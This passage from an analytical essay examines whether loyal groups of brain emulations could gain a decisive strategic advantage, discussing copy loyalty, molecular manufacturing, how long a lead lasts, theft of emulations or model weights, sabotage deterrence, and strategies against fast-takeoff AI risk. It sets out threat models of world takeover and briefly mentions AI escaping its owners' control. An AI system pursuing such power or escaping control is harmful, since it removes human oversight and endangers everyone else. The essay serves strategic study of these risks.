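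Finally, Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains that Shulman attributes to self-sacrifice. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough food, and the better farms won without farmers having to share values with their competitors. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to have its life end when it can no longer pay for hardware. People who accept such terms peacefully would have an advantage, but this takes much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

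Hanson concedes that groups of copies would be somewhat larger and better coordinated than today's teams. It would make sense to train one emulation intensively for a range of tasks and then fill all those jobs with copies of it. The copies would agree with one another more easily than ordinary colleagues do.

Both writers rely on guesses at the points where they disagree. Shulman doesn't show that anyone could verify loyalty, or that a group could prevent drift without losing what its members had learned. Hanson doesn't estimate the resources needed to detect and correct drift, and the historical pattern comes from groups of different individuals whom nobody could restart from a saved state. That pattern is good evidence about copies that have spent years apart, but weak evidence about copies that have just started work. No copies of a person exist yet, so nobody has measured how fast they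 would drift.

Hanson's objections weaken the prediction of civilisation-wide superorganisms more than they weaken the argument about strategic advantage. A group of 50 copies is about the size of a small company, and Hanson's concession suggests that it would hold together better than most companies of that size. The point about contracts also matters less here, because contracts need someone to enforce them, and a group trying to become the highest authority in the world can't rely on courts to enforce agreements with its own members.

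Premise 2, that copies can act as one, therefore seems plausible for a small team over a few years of subjective time, and for very large numbers of guards. It is much less plausible for 25,000 researchers who need to specialise and who each experience 20 years. They would probably need managers, incentives and internal security, as any large organisation does.

### Merging minds

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) suggest a different way to unite people: connecting their brains until each can consciously use what the other knows. In living people this would take an enormous number of connections. The bundle between the two halves of a human brain has 200 to 250 million fibres, while a brain implant they cite from 2006 had 96 electrodes. For two emulations on the same computer, linking a neuron in one brain to a neuron in the other might be no different from linking two neurons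 within a single brain.

If minds could merge, specialists could pool their knowledge, which would answer much of Hanson's objection about templates. Sotala and Valpola also expect merging to reduce free-riding, because members who merge can assure each other that they are fully committed to the same goal. But they leave open whether knowledge can move from one mind to another without bringing values along, which is close to Hanson's worry about separating knowledge from values. Merging could also produce preferences that neither mind had before, and an enemy might build a flawed mind to join the group and damage it.

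### Would a copy accept deletion?

All of Shulman's mechanisms need people who will accept being deleted repeatedly. Shulman thinks some people's existing beliefs would allow this. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity rather than identity. On this kind of view, deleting an emulation and starting a copy saved the night before is like waking up with no memory of a night out, a comparison Shulman takes from Hanson's 1994 essay. The emulation loses a day, but most of what it cares about in its own survival continues. By the same reasoning, a copy that has run for ten years would lose much more if deleted.

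Other people might accept deletion for the sake of a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

Shulman cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers as evidence about personal identity. One question concerned Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. About 36% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies. In comparable departments in 2020, the figures were 36% and 34%. Among a wider group of philosophers also surveyed in 2020, 35% answered that the traveller survives and 40% that the traveller dies.

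The newer survey added a question about whether a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. Of about 1,000 philosophers who answered, 27.5% chose survival and 54% chose death. Among those who chose one of these two answers, 39% of specialists in the philosophy of mind chose survival, compared with 32% of the rest.

These answers bear only indirectly on superorganisms, because both questions concern a person with a single successor. Shulman acknowledges that the 2009 survey didn't ask about "copy-siblings", who split from a common original and then live separately. A project also needs only a few suitable people, whatever most philosophers think. Volunteers for a scan that destroys the brain will tend to be people who expect to survive it. In the 2020 survey, philosophers who thought that someone could survive emulation were much more likely to think that someone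 could survive the teletransporter (a correlation of 0.65). The first emulations may therefore come largely from the minority whose views make deletion easiest to accept.

Willingness to be copied isn't enough to make the copies a loyal group. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* argues that it would be easy to find volunteers among egoists who don't identify with their copies and so don't care what happens to them. These volunteers would make terrible members of a superorganism, because each copy would also be an egoist and would wake up to find that it was the one facing deletion.

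Shulman offers a partial remedy. Suppose A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both. A's wishes are best satisfied if B and C also care equally about each other. So even someone who cares only about their own future selves has a reason, before the split, to accept training that makes the copies care for one another. After the split it may be too late, because B might by then care only about itself.

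Consent before the scan also doesn't settle whether deleting copies is acceptable. Bostrom and Shulman believe that an accurate emulation would be conscious and that a person could survive as one, but they warn that informed consent isn't always enough to protect a digital mind. Someone might have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant person might copy themselves into "an enormous exploited underclass". Either could be true of a superorganism, since it selects people who accept deletion and then trains them to accept it more readily. A government that shared this concern might outlaw the practice, which would force groups that depended on it to work in secret or move to a country that allowed it.

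## Could fast minds use nanotechnology to gain physical power?

A loyal group of emulations would still run in a data centre and depend on outsiders for electricity, cooling and spare parts. A hostile government could cut the power or send in troops. The group could earn money, find weaknesses in other people's software and advise its human partners. But it would need physical equipment to hold territory or shut down a rival's laboratory, and other people own nearly all the factories that make such equipment.

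Molecular manufacturing became the standard answer because it seemed to make those factories unnecessary. If one machine could build a wide range of products from common chemicals, including copies of itself, a small group could start with one and soon have as many as it could supply with materials and energy. The group would also need designs, but fast minds could work on those before the machine existed. Bostrom noted in 2002 that the technology would need neither rare materials nor large, conspicuous plants, so outsiders would find it harder to control than nuclear weapons.

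### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of atomically precise manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992). Open Philanthropy's short review *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) describes the mature technology as a "nanofactory" that might fit on a desk and would take in simple molecules containing common elements such as carbon, oxygen and silicon. Tiny mechanical devices would grip reactive molecules and bring them together in a programmed order, so that each bonded where the design required. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in solution until they happen to meet. The nanofactory would work from a data file, as a 3D printer does, and produce objects large enough to use.

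According to *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, a survey of ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, the word "nanotechnology" originally meant a powerful manufacturing technology and now means making anything small. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is much less ambitious than the original idea.

Drexler calculated that each device could perform more than a million operations a second, and that a system of them could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Production systems could double their own capital stock in the same time. At that rate, one kilogram of machinery would grow to about a million tonnes in 30 doublings, or three and a half days. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told Open Philanthropy that a nation with a large enough lead might expand its arsenal so quickly that it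 gained a decisive military advantage.

Growth could not continue at that rate for long. During the last of those 30 doublings, the machines would have to take in 50 tonnes of raw material every second, with enough power and cooling to process it. The group would reach the limits of ordinary mines, roads and power stations well before then. Still, even a few thousand tonnes of machinery that can make almost any industrial product would be a large asset for a group that had no factories a week earlier.

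### Smalley's objections and the 2006 assessment

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He reasoned that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, and that the fingers needed to hold each one would not all fit because they would be made of atoms too.

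Drexler replied that no proposal needed such fingers. A device only has to hold the molecule it delivers, and the reaction then depends on the chemistry of the two surfaces. The argument ended in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, where *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced both men as among nanotechnology's biggest advocates. By then Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired. But Smalley now argued that such tools work only in water, which would rule out many of the materials a nanofactory was supposed to make. In a 2004 letter, which the institute reprinted as *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler answered that no scientist had been willing to endorse this claim. That is weak evidence against it, since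 chemists may have had no interest in joining the quarrel.

The US Congress had meanwhile asked the National Academies to study the question. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the resulting report, gives a cautious answer. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom. If the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years, industry would reach that scale in about 40 years, around 2046.

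Building large objects is much harder. The committee thought it would take a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency, and concluded that the levels engineers could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Computer models might show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it with tools that did not yet exist. The committee compared Drexler's work to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Engineers later built space rockets but have not built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Drexler's proposals would work. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

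Open Philanthropy points out that the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. The five specialists it consulted, including Drexler and Phoenix, generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix thought it might take as little as a decade to develop with enough money and agreement on a method, while the other three expected it to take longer.

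### What researchers could build by 2026

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) found that the field was still in its early stages and that its literature was full of old and speculative papers. Since then, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has produced the kind of demonstration the committee wanted.

The company's method, which it described in 2025, reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, in which a sharp metal tip moves over a flat surface. In this version, tall molecules stand on the surface and a flat silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule acts as the tip that images the chip and as a tool that can add atoms to it or remove them.

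Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to place carbon atoms in pairs. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, on a chip with a protective layer of hydrogen. They removed two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive site and took the protective iodine atom off a tool molecule. With the voltage off, they moved the chip towards the tool in steps of 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) until a bond formed. When they pulled the chip away, the carbon pair stayed on it in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They could also add a second pair to the first to make a chain of four atoms. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms.

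In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) also removed silicon atoms. Their original tool left carbon behind about half the time and often removed a silicon atom instead, so they could rarely plan more than about five steps. They then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in a row to form an L shape.

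These results count against both of Smalley's objections. The tool held only the atoms it was delivering, the silicon crystal kept the others in place, and there was no water. They don't show that anyone can do this on an industrial scale. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. At 93% success per step, nine steps would all succeed about half the time, and 100 steps about once in 1,400 tries. A practical machine would need far better tools or a reliable way to fix mistakes. Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom that one step had left on the surface, which they call a preliminary form of error correction.

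Other teams have made progress with different methods. In January 2026, Gazeta.ru's *Химики впервые научились удалять отдельные атомы из молекул* (2026) reported that chemists had used electrical pulses to remove a chosen oxygen atom from the core of a single molecule, although in most cases the atom only moved to the molecule's edge. In September, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) described an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that arranges molecules with little human help. According to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, the system pushed 37 carbon monoxide molecules into a honeycomb on a copper surface in about 900 moves over more than 25 hours. Each move took about a minute. Drexler's devices would work 60 million times faster and would form strong bonds, whereas the Oak Ridge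 system only slid molecules around.

### Fast thinking and slow experiments

To close this gap, emulations would have to do experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make a microscope move faster. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, each one-minute move at Oak Ridge would seem to last almost 17 hours, and the whole honeycomb would seem to take nearly three years.

Suppose that a share f of a project's time goes on physical work that nobody can hurry, and that the rest is thinking, which now runs s times faster. A project that used to take one year then takes f + (1 − f)/s years, so the overall gain is

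1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If a tenth of the work is physical and thinking runs 1,000 times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. The speed-up can never exceed ten, however fast the thinking gets, because the limit is 1/f, where f is the physical share of the work. The table compares a thousandfold speed-up in thinking with the fivefold one that the 2026 hardware memo describes as feasible.

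| Share of time that is physical work | Gain if thinking is 5 times faster | Gain if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 500 |

If ordinary researchers needed 40 years to develop molecular manufacturing, and a tenth of that time was physical work, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would still need about four years, because the physical work would take as long as before. At five times human speed they would need about 11 years, much longer than the four-year lead in Salamon's example. Many copies could speed up any thinking that they could divide among themselves, but not the experiments.

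Nobody has measured f for this kind of research. The Oak Ridge run suggests it could be large. The 900 moves took about 15 of the 25 hours, so even if everything else had been instantaneous, the run would have been only about 1.7 times faster. But that was one construction job, and a whole research programme also includes a lot of design and analysis.

Those who expect a rapid breakthrough can reply that f isn't fixed. Very fast thinkers would lose a great deal of time to experiments, so they would reorganise their work to need fewer of them. They could simulate a reaction before trying it, run many experiments at once, and design later stages of the factory while waiting for results from the earlier ones.

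Simulation has a mixed record in this field. The calculations by Cowie and colleagues correctly predicted that both the carbon pair and the four-atom chain would form. But whether the carbon stays on the chip depends on which of two bonds breaks first, and the calculated strengths of those bonds differ by only about 1%. It took experiments to show that the carbon nearly always stays. The team also kept getting one unwanted structure, and it can't yet tell which of two possible explanations is right. Better software would presumably help, and emulated programmers could write it. But the simulations would still run at the speed of ordinary computers, so some of the time saved on experiments would be spent waiting for simulations to finish.

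Running experiments in parallel looks more promising, as long as they don't depend on one another. If physical work is a tenth of the project and thinking is 1,000 times faster, the whole project goes 9.9 times faster. With 100 sets of equipment, that rises to about 85 times if the group can spread 90% of the experimental work across them, but only about 19 times if it can spread half. Sun (2026), in *中国原子级制造*, reports that a facility at Nanjing University can generate thousands of new artificial molecules in five minutes. This would be very useful for finding which of many candidates works, but less so for building a machine in which each part has to work before anyone can test the next.

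This equipment also brings back the problem that molecular manufacturing was meant to solve, because a group with 100 low-temperature microscopes needs suppliers, technicians and a large building, and its rivals may notice. The specialists who spoke to Open Philanthropy thought dangerous progress was very unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government ran a secret programme. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was.

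The bottleneck should ease once the first nanofactory works, because it could make prototypes and laboratory equipment on the spot. Progress might therefore be slow for years and then very fast, since many finished designs would be ready to build. That would favour the group with the most working designs. Untested designs would probably contain many mistakes, which the group would have to find by experiment.

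### Which would come first?

The argument so far assumes that emulations arrive first and then develop molecular manufacturing. Bostrom considered the opposite order in 2002. He generally wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. The dangerous uses of nanotechnology seemed easier to develop than defences against them, and a superintelligence could shorten the time between the two. Nanotechnology, however, would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was for people who think it important to reach superintelligence through emulation rather than AI, because nanotechnology "would greatly facilitate uploading".

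If scanning a brain requires advanced nanotechnology, somebody must have that technology before the first emulation exists, so emulations can't be what gives their owners a monopoly on it. Whoever has it may already be powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Alternatively, several countries may have it, in which case the first group to emulate a brain faces rivals who can also build equipment very quickly.

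Current methods of scanning a preserved brain in slices don't need nanoscale robots, and it isn't clear that such robots would do better. The 2026 memo, which mentions nanobots in passing, doubts that even a superintelligent AI could find a fundamentally different way to scan a brain. The scanner would have to collect petabytes of data from details about 15 nanometres across, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. For a living brain, no known channel could carry that much information out without damaging the tissue. Its author admits not having thought hard about alternatives, and the objection is weaker for a dead brain, which robots could take apart as they recorded it.

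Nanotechnology might help more with running emulations than with scanning. Drexler's figures include computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. The memo's unoptimised brain model needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so if an instruction counts as one operation, such a machine could do the arithmetic for an emulation on about 1,400 watts, roughly what a hairdryer uses. If a group's first few emulations were slow and expensive, molecular manufacturing could therefore give it the hardware for many more, as well as physical power, but those first emulations would have to invent the technology without that hardware.

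The order also depends on what others do in the meantime. Sun reports that Song Fengqi, head of an institute for atomic manufacturing at Nanjing University, expects a wave of industrial applications within ten years, though Song includes thin films and chip processing as well as building with single atoms. De novo AI is already operating the microscope at Oak Ridge. If the memo is right that human emulation won't arrive before the mid-2040s without AGI, the first emulations will probably start with much better tools than today's, and their rivals will have had those tools for years.

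## Could one group keep its lead over its rivals?

How much a lead is worth depends on how fast technology is changing. In the Middle Ages, an army gained little advantage from having weapons ten years newer than its enemy's. The best fleets of 1850, however, were obsolete by 1860, because iron-hulled steamships could destroy them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used cases like this to argue that one project could gain the ability to take over the world even if progress stayed gradual. Kokotajlo was writing about AI, but most of the argument applies to any technology that speeds up research.

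### How short a lead could be decisive?

Kokotajlo borrows a forecast from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo then estimates that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, Kokotajlo rates the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the whole world of 1910 on the Elo scale used for chess players, which means roughly a 90% chance of winning. If change is ten times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. If it is 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months should be enough, and technology projects often have leads of that size today.

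No country got 30 years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution, because inventions leaked. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo expects a single project to keep secrets better than a whole economy can, and doubts that leaks will speed up as much as technology does, because people and institutions will be much the same. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that one AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

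Kokotajlo admits that the historical comparison is rough. It also compares countries, while the forecast is about projects. The Germany of 1939 would have taken its factories, oil stocks and trained army back to 1910. A laboratory 30 years ahead of its time has only its knowledge and whatever equipment it owns.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and withdrew the main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The original post had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a group has secret ideas that its rivals would need three years to discover. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rivals will need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the group must have ten times as many secrets. It could manage this if it made all its discoveries itself, because each secret would help it find more. But if 90% of its new ideas come from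 public research, its rivals get most of the same boost. Keeping a three-year lead is then almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

For emulation, the correction matters most if other technology has already sped up everyone's research. If only one group has emulations and its rivals still work at the normal human pace, secrets that would give it a four-year lead still do. But if AI has made all research ten times faster, the same secrets give it a lead of less than five months. Emulations running at five times human speed would then do two years of thinking during the lead instead of 20. The second case seems more likely if human emulation doesn't arrive until the 2040s.

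Keeping secrets also costs money. A project that sells nothing depends on its backers, and in a very fast-growing economy, backers who can afford it one year may be poor compared with its rivals' backers three years later. A government avoids this problem because its tax revenue grows with the economy. Christiano found it plausible that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control of that government, for instance through lobbying.

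Rivals might also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo, because progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. Pooling looks easier for emulation if the rivals lack only chips or brain data, which they can share by contract. If the coalition overtook the leader, it might gain the decisive advantage itself, though its members would still have to agree on how to use it.

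### Can a lead grow by itself?

A leader could also use the income from its lead to extend that lead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two economic blocs in a world where AGI can do any job that people do. One bloc starts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and its head start then fades. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, AI use and amount of hardware.

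When hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, two equations describe what happens:

dx/dt = p·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + q·z

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. p and q are the rates at which the two gaps would change by themselves. If p is −0.14, imitation halves the quality gap about every five years. If p is positive, the quality gap grows because better AI helps its owner improve AI further. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use.

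Even if each gap would close by itself, the two gaps can keep each other growing. When p and q are both negative, this happens if βρ is greater than pq. For example, if p and q are both −0.2, the gaps grow if β and ρ are each even slightly above 0.2. In practice the leader would soon run short of hardware, but its lead could still grow if it used its extra income to build data centres faster than the follower could.

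Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In 2,024 of them, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The table shows how often this happened, by length of head start and by how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
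| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The blocs were heading back towards equality in about a fifth of the simulations, and this share barely changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but whether the gap grew depended mainly on the feedback.

Sytsma warns against reading these results as forecasts. They depend on the ranges chosen for the simulations, which drew p evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of them included AI that widens its own lead. Those simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme gaps. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so simulations (between 5% and 6%) ended with an extreme gap. The model also assumes that catching up gets no easier as the gap widens, and it leaves out alliances and AI that escapes its owners' control. A hundredfold gap in income also would not by itself neutralise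 a rival's nuclear weapons.

Some of this carries over to emulations. An emulation that can do the job of the person it was copied from fits the assumption that machines can replace workers, at least for work at a computer. Its owner could copy whatever it learned on the job, which would strengthen the feedback from use to quality. The value of p is the hardest to carry over, because Sytsma based the upper limit for p on estimates of how much AI could speed up AI software research, and nobody has comparable estimates for emulated engineers working on emulation.

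If p is negative for emulation, a growing lead would depend mostly on reinvested income, and emulations would first have to earn more than they cost. At the 2026 hardware memo's prices, very few would. A government might pay for emulations anyway, but it would lose money on them.

A follower would also have time to react, so a leader that relied on reinvestment would be vulnerable to its rivals for years. In Sytsma's simulations, extreme gaps took about ten years on average to develop with self-improving AI and longer without it. Sytsma also simulated a follower that restricted the leader's access to chips and other supplies once the leader was five times richer. Medium-strength restrictions prevented 67.5% of extreme gaps without self-improving AI, but only 6.2% with it. The first figure comes from only about 80 simulations, but the difference is large.

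### Would the first group sell its emulations?

Hanson expects emulation to develop much like other industries. His 2008 blog post *Emulations Go Foom* describes several competing projects, one of which starts selling emulated labour once it costs well below the wages of some profession. Different projects may be the first to emulate a brain, the first to sell emulated labour, and the first to make emulations very cheap. Making them that cheap depends on thousands of small improvements and on dealing well with suppliers and regulators. The most successful firm might make trillions of dollars, and its home country might become as dominant as Britain once was, but nobody takes over the world. Many firms and investors end up owning parts of an economy that, by Hanson's estimate, might double every few weeks.

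When growth is this fast, a short delay leaves a group far behind. If output doubled every month, a group that started seven months before its rivals would have grown 128-fold by the time they began. That lead would be larger than the one Sytsma's leaders took about ten years to build. So Hanson's scenario works only if rivals join the boom almost at once, by renting emulations, copying the technology or developing their own.

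Shulman doubted that the first group would let them. In comments on Hanson's post and in a reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he argued that selling the technology would end the group's monopoly, because the group couldn't rely on patents. It would do better to keep its emulations in-house and have them improve the software. It could raise money by selling music, books and computer games online without revealing who made them. This would work only once an emulated novelist cost less than a human one, but Hanson's firms would have to wait until about the same point.

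Shulman expressed the gain from keeping emulations at home as an equation:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations, h is the amount of hardware, and e is how many emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. More research raises e, which allows more research. In the equation, ten times the hardware only makes the same sequence of improvements happen ten times faster. It doesn't produce the immediate explosion of improvement that Shulman expected for a group with ten times the hardware needed for steady growth. Whether the improvements speed up or die away depends on how e responds to research, and Hanson expects the easy savings to run out quickly. But a leader with much more hardware than its rivals could get through all the easy savings before the rivals found the first few.

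Hanson also objected that a group loses income by using its own emulations. If it could rent out an emulated engineer for $1,000 a day, putting that engineer to work on its own research costs it $1,000 a day. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the leader would still get its researchers at cost while everyone else paid the market price. Hanson's point holds if rivals can rent emulated engineers too. If the leader refuses to rent them out, even rich rivals can hire only existing human experts. The leader therefore gets its advantage by refusing to rent, and has to give up a lot of income to keep it.

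The two also disagreed about what governments would do. Shulman thought no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands, since it could push wages below what people need to live on and upset the military balance. Hanson saw no reason it would make conflict more likely than any other technology that undercuts competitors, and warned that states which expect total war tend to bring it about. When Hanson asked whether any social scientist found Shulman's claims remotely plausible, the economist James Miller answered "Yes." Not all economists accept Hanson's picture of this economy. A 2016 Econlib review of his later book *The Age of Em* granted that emulation would work but complained that the reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous".

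Shulman seems more convincing about governments, because the changes that Hanson himself predicts are too large for governments to ignore. But if one state takes over its leading project, others can take over theirs. States would then be racing each other instead of companies competing in a market, and a single state would win only if it was already far ahead or could keep the technology from the rest.

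### Could rivals steal an emulation?

Hanson expected information about progress to leak often enough to keep leads small. Shulman pointed out that armed forces have kept many secrets for long periods when the people involved believed in the cause. The Manhattan Project struggled to keep secrets from the Soviet Union because some of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it was better at keeping them from Nazi Germany. A group staffed by copies of one loyal person might be very good at keeping secrets from rivals who had to recruit a human spy.

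The leading group would still have to protect its computers. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concluded that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can stop others from stealing computing time, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if they can't. Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers were slower, because its effects would then be more gradual.

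Evidence from AI suggests that secrets will be difficult to protect. A RAND report on AI model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) found that protecting them from the most capable attackers would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo called it "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model. This makes it harder to rely on the 2019 argument, which depends on secrets staying safe for months or years.

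A saved mind would be harder to steal than an AI model because it is so much larger. Copying the 3.5 petabytes of a running emulation over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take about a month, compared with 13 minutes for a one-terabyte AI model. Compression would shorten this, and an insider could carry storage drives out of the building. The thief would need about 20,000 chips to run the emulation at full speed, which rules out most criminals but not a rival state. Running emulations secretly on stolen computing time would also be hard, because so many chips would have to be close together and tightly connected. If engineers reduced the requirement to 20 chips, many more people could run a stolen emulation.

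The thief would also have to get the emulation to cooperate. A stolen AI model will generally work for whoever runs it, but a copy of a loyal colleague may refuse until the thief finds a threat or trick that works on it. A rival trying to catch up might gain more by stealing the software and the functional model, then scanning someone loyal to its own side. The functional model could also be easier to copy, because it might take up far less space than a person's memories.

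Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured developing emulation openly, with published methods and free software. They thought openness would make emulation safer if the computers running it could be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they couldn't. Openness would also largely remove the technical lead that the plan for strategic advantage depends on. A group might still lead by having more chips, but rivals could see that and build more of their own.

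### Could rivals destroy the lead by force?

A rival that can't copy the technology might try to stop the leader from using it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states already face this prospect with AI. If one state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligent AI, its rivals must fear that it will either succeed or lose control of the AI. They can respond with spying, then hidden sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres or wider hostilities. The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

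They think a large project would be very hard to protect from such attacks. Satellites can see big data centres, and nobody can currently defend those above ground from hypersonic missiles. Underground data centres could take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could sabotage them during construction.

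Emulation needs similar buildings. Fifty emulations would need a million H100 chips, which would draw about 700 megawatts before cooling, as much as a medium-sized city. One emulation would need 20,000 chips drawing about 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use. Either way, rivals could find the building, but a satellite picture wouldn't show whether it was running emulations or an AI service.

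Secrecy matters most if neuroscience is the last obstacle to emulation. Existing data centres could then switch from AI to emulations within weeks, with no new construction for rivals to notice. Rivals would have to learn of the breakthrough through spies, or attack on suspicion. If computing power is the last obstacle, rivals would have years to watch the leader build more of it and could build as much themselves.

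An attack would also have to do lasting damage. The leader could keep copies of its saved minds and software in several places, so if an attack destroyed a data centre, the leader would lose hardware and time but not the technology. But replacing a million chips might take longer than the lead would have lasted. If rivals were a year behind and the attack delayed the leader by a year, they would catch up without stealing anything.

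Shulman's 2008 scenario assumes that other countries would not attack the leading nation because an attack would mean nuclear war. That nation puts loyal emulations in charge of its military robots and police work, and before long it extends its control to the rest of the planet. Hendrycks and colleagues are more persuasive about the early stages, because hidden sabotage gives rivals an option short of war. But a state that believed it was close to permanent safety might tolerate a great deal of sabotage, or threaten to retaliate with missiles. Nobody knows whether its rivals would back down, since no state has yet faced this choice over AI or emulation.

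Deterrence could also stop a group that did not want to rule anyone. A project that used its emulations only for safety research would need the same chips and secrecy as one that planned a takeover, so its rivals would have the same reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would let them spare data centres that do ordinary work. Shulman also preferred treaties backed by inspection to trusting the leading group's motives. A group that accepted inspectors could keep working but would have to give up much of the secrecy that protected its lead.

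## Would having emulation first lower the danger from AI?

A group that kept its lead in emulation could reduce the danger from unfriendly AI in two ways. It could use treaties, sabotage or force to stop everyone else from building such an AI, which requires power over other people. Or it could leave its rivals alone and have its emulations work out how to make AI safe, which mostly requires time. But research alone may not be enough, because even if one laboratory builds a safe AI, another could still build an unsafe one.

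### What would end the danger?

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, starts from the problem that risk accumulates if every advanced AI project carries some chance of a fatal fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself far beyond human ability before anyone can react. If that chance is r for each project, and the projects are independent, humanity survives n of them with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At 5% per project, the chance of survival falls to about 49% after 14 projects and 8% after 50. Safer projects would slow the decline, but it would continue until something ended the period of risk.

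Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end it:

- international coordination, in which states agree to control dangerous projects;
- a sovereign AI, which acts in the world on its own judgement and prevents the danger itself;
- an AI-empowered project, whose human members use AI to gain the power to prevent it;
- some other decisive technological advantage.

Emulation fits most naturally under the last of these, since its owners would get their advantage from copied people. It could also help states coordinate if they trusted emulated inspectors, and emulated researchers could design a sovereign AI.

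Any strategy also has to account for governments, which may nationalise, regulate or restrict AI projects, and for the extra work of making an AI controllable once someone knows how to build it. Dewey warns that many projects may be unable or unwilling to do that work. This is a problem for the modest version of the argument, in which emulated researchers work out how to make AI safe and nobody takes over the world, because someone would still have to make the solution easy enough for every project to adopt, or make it compulsory.

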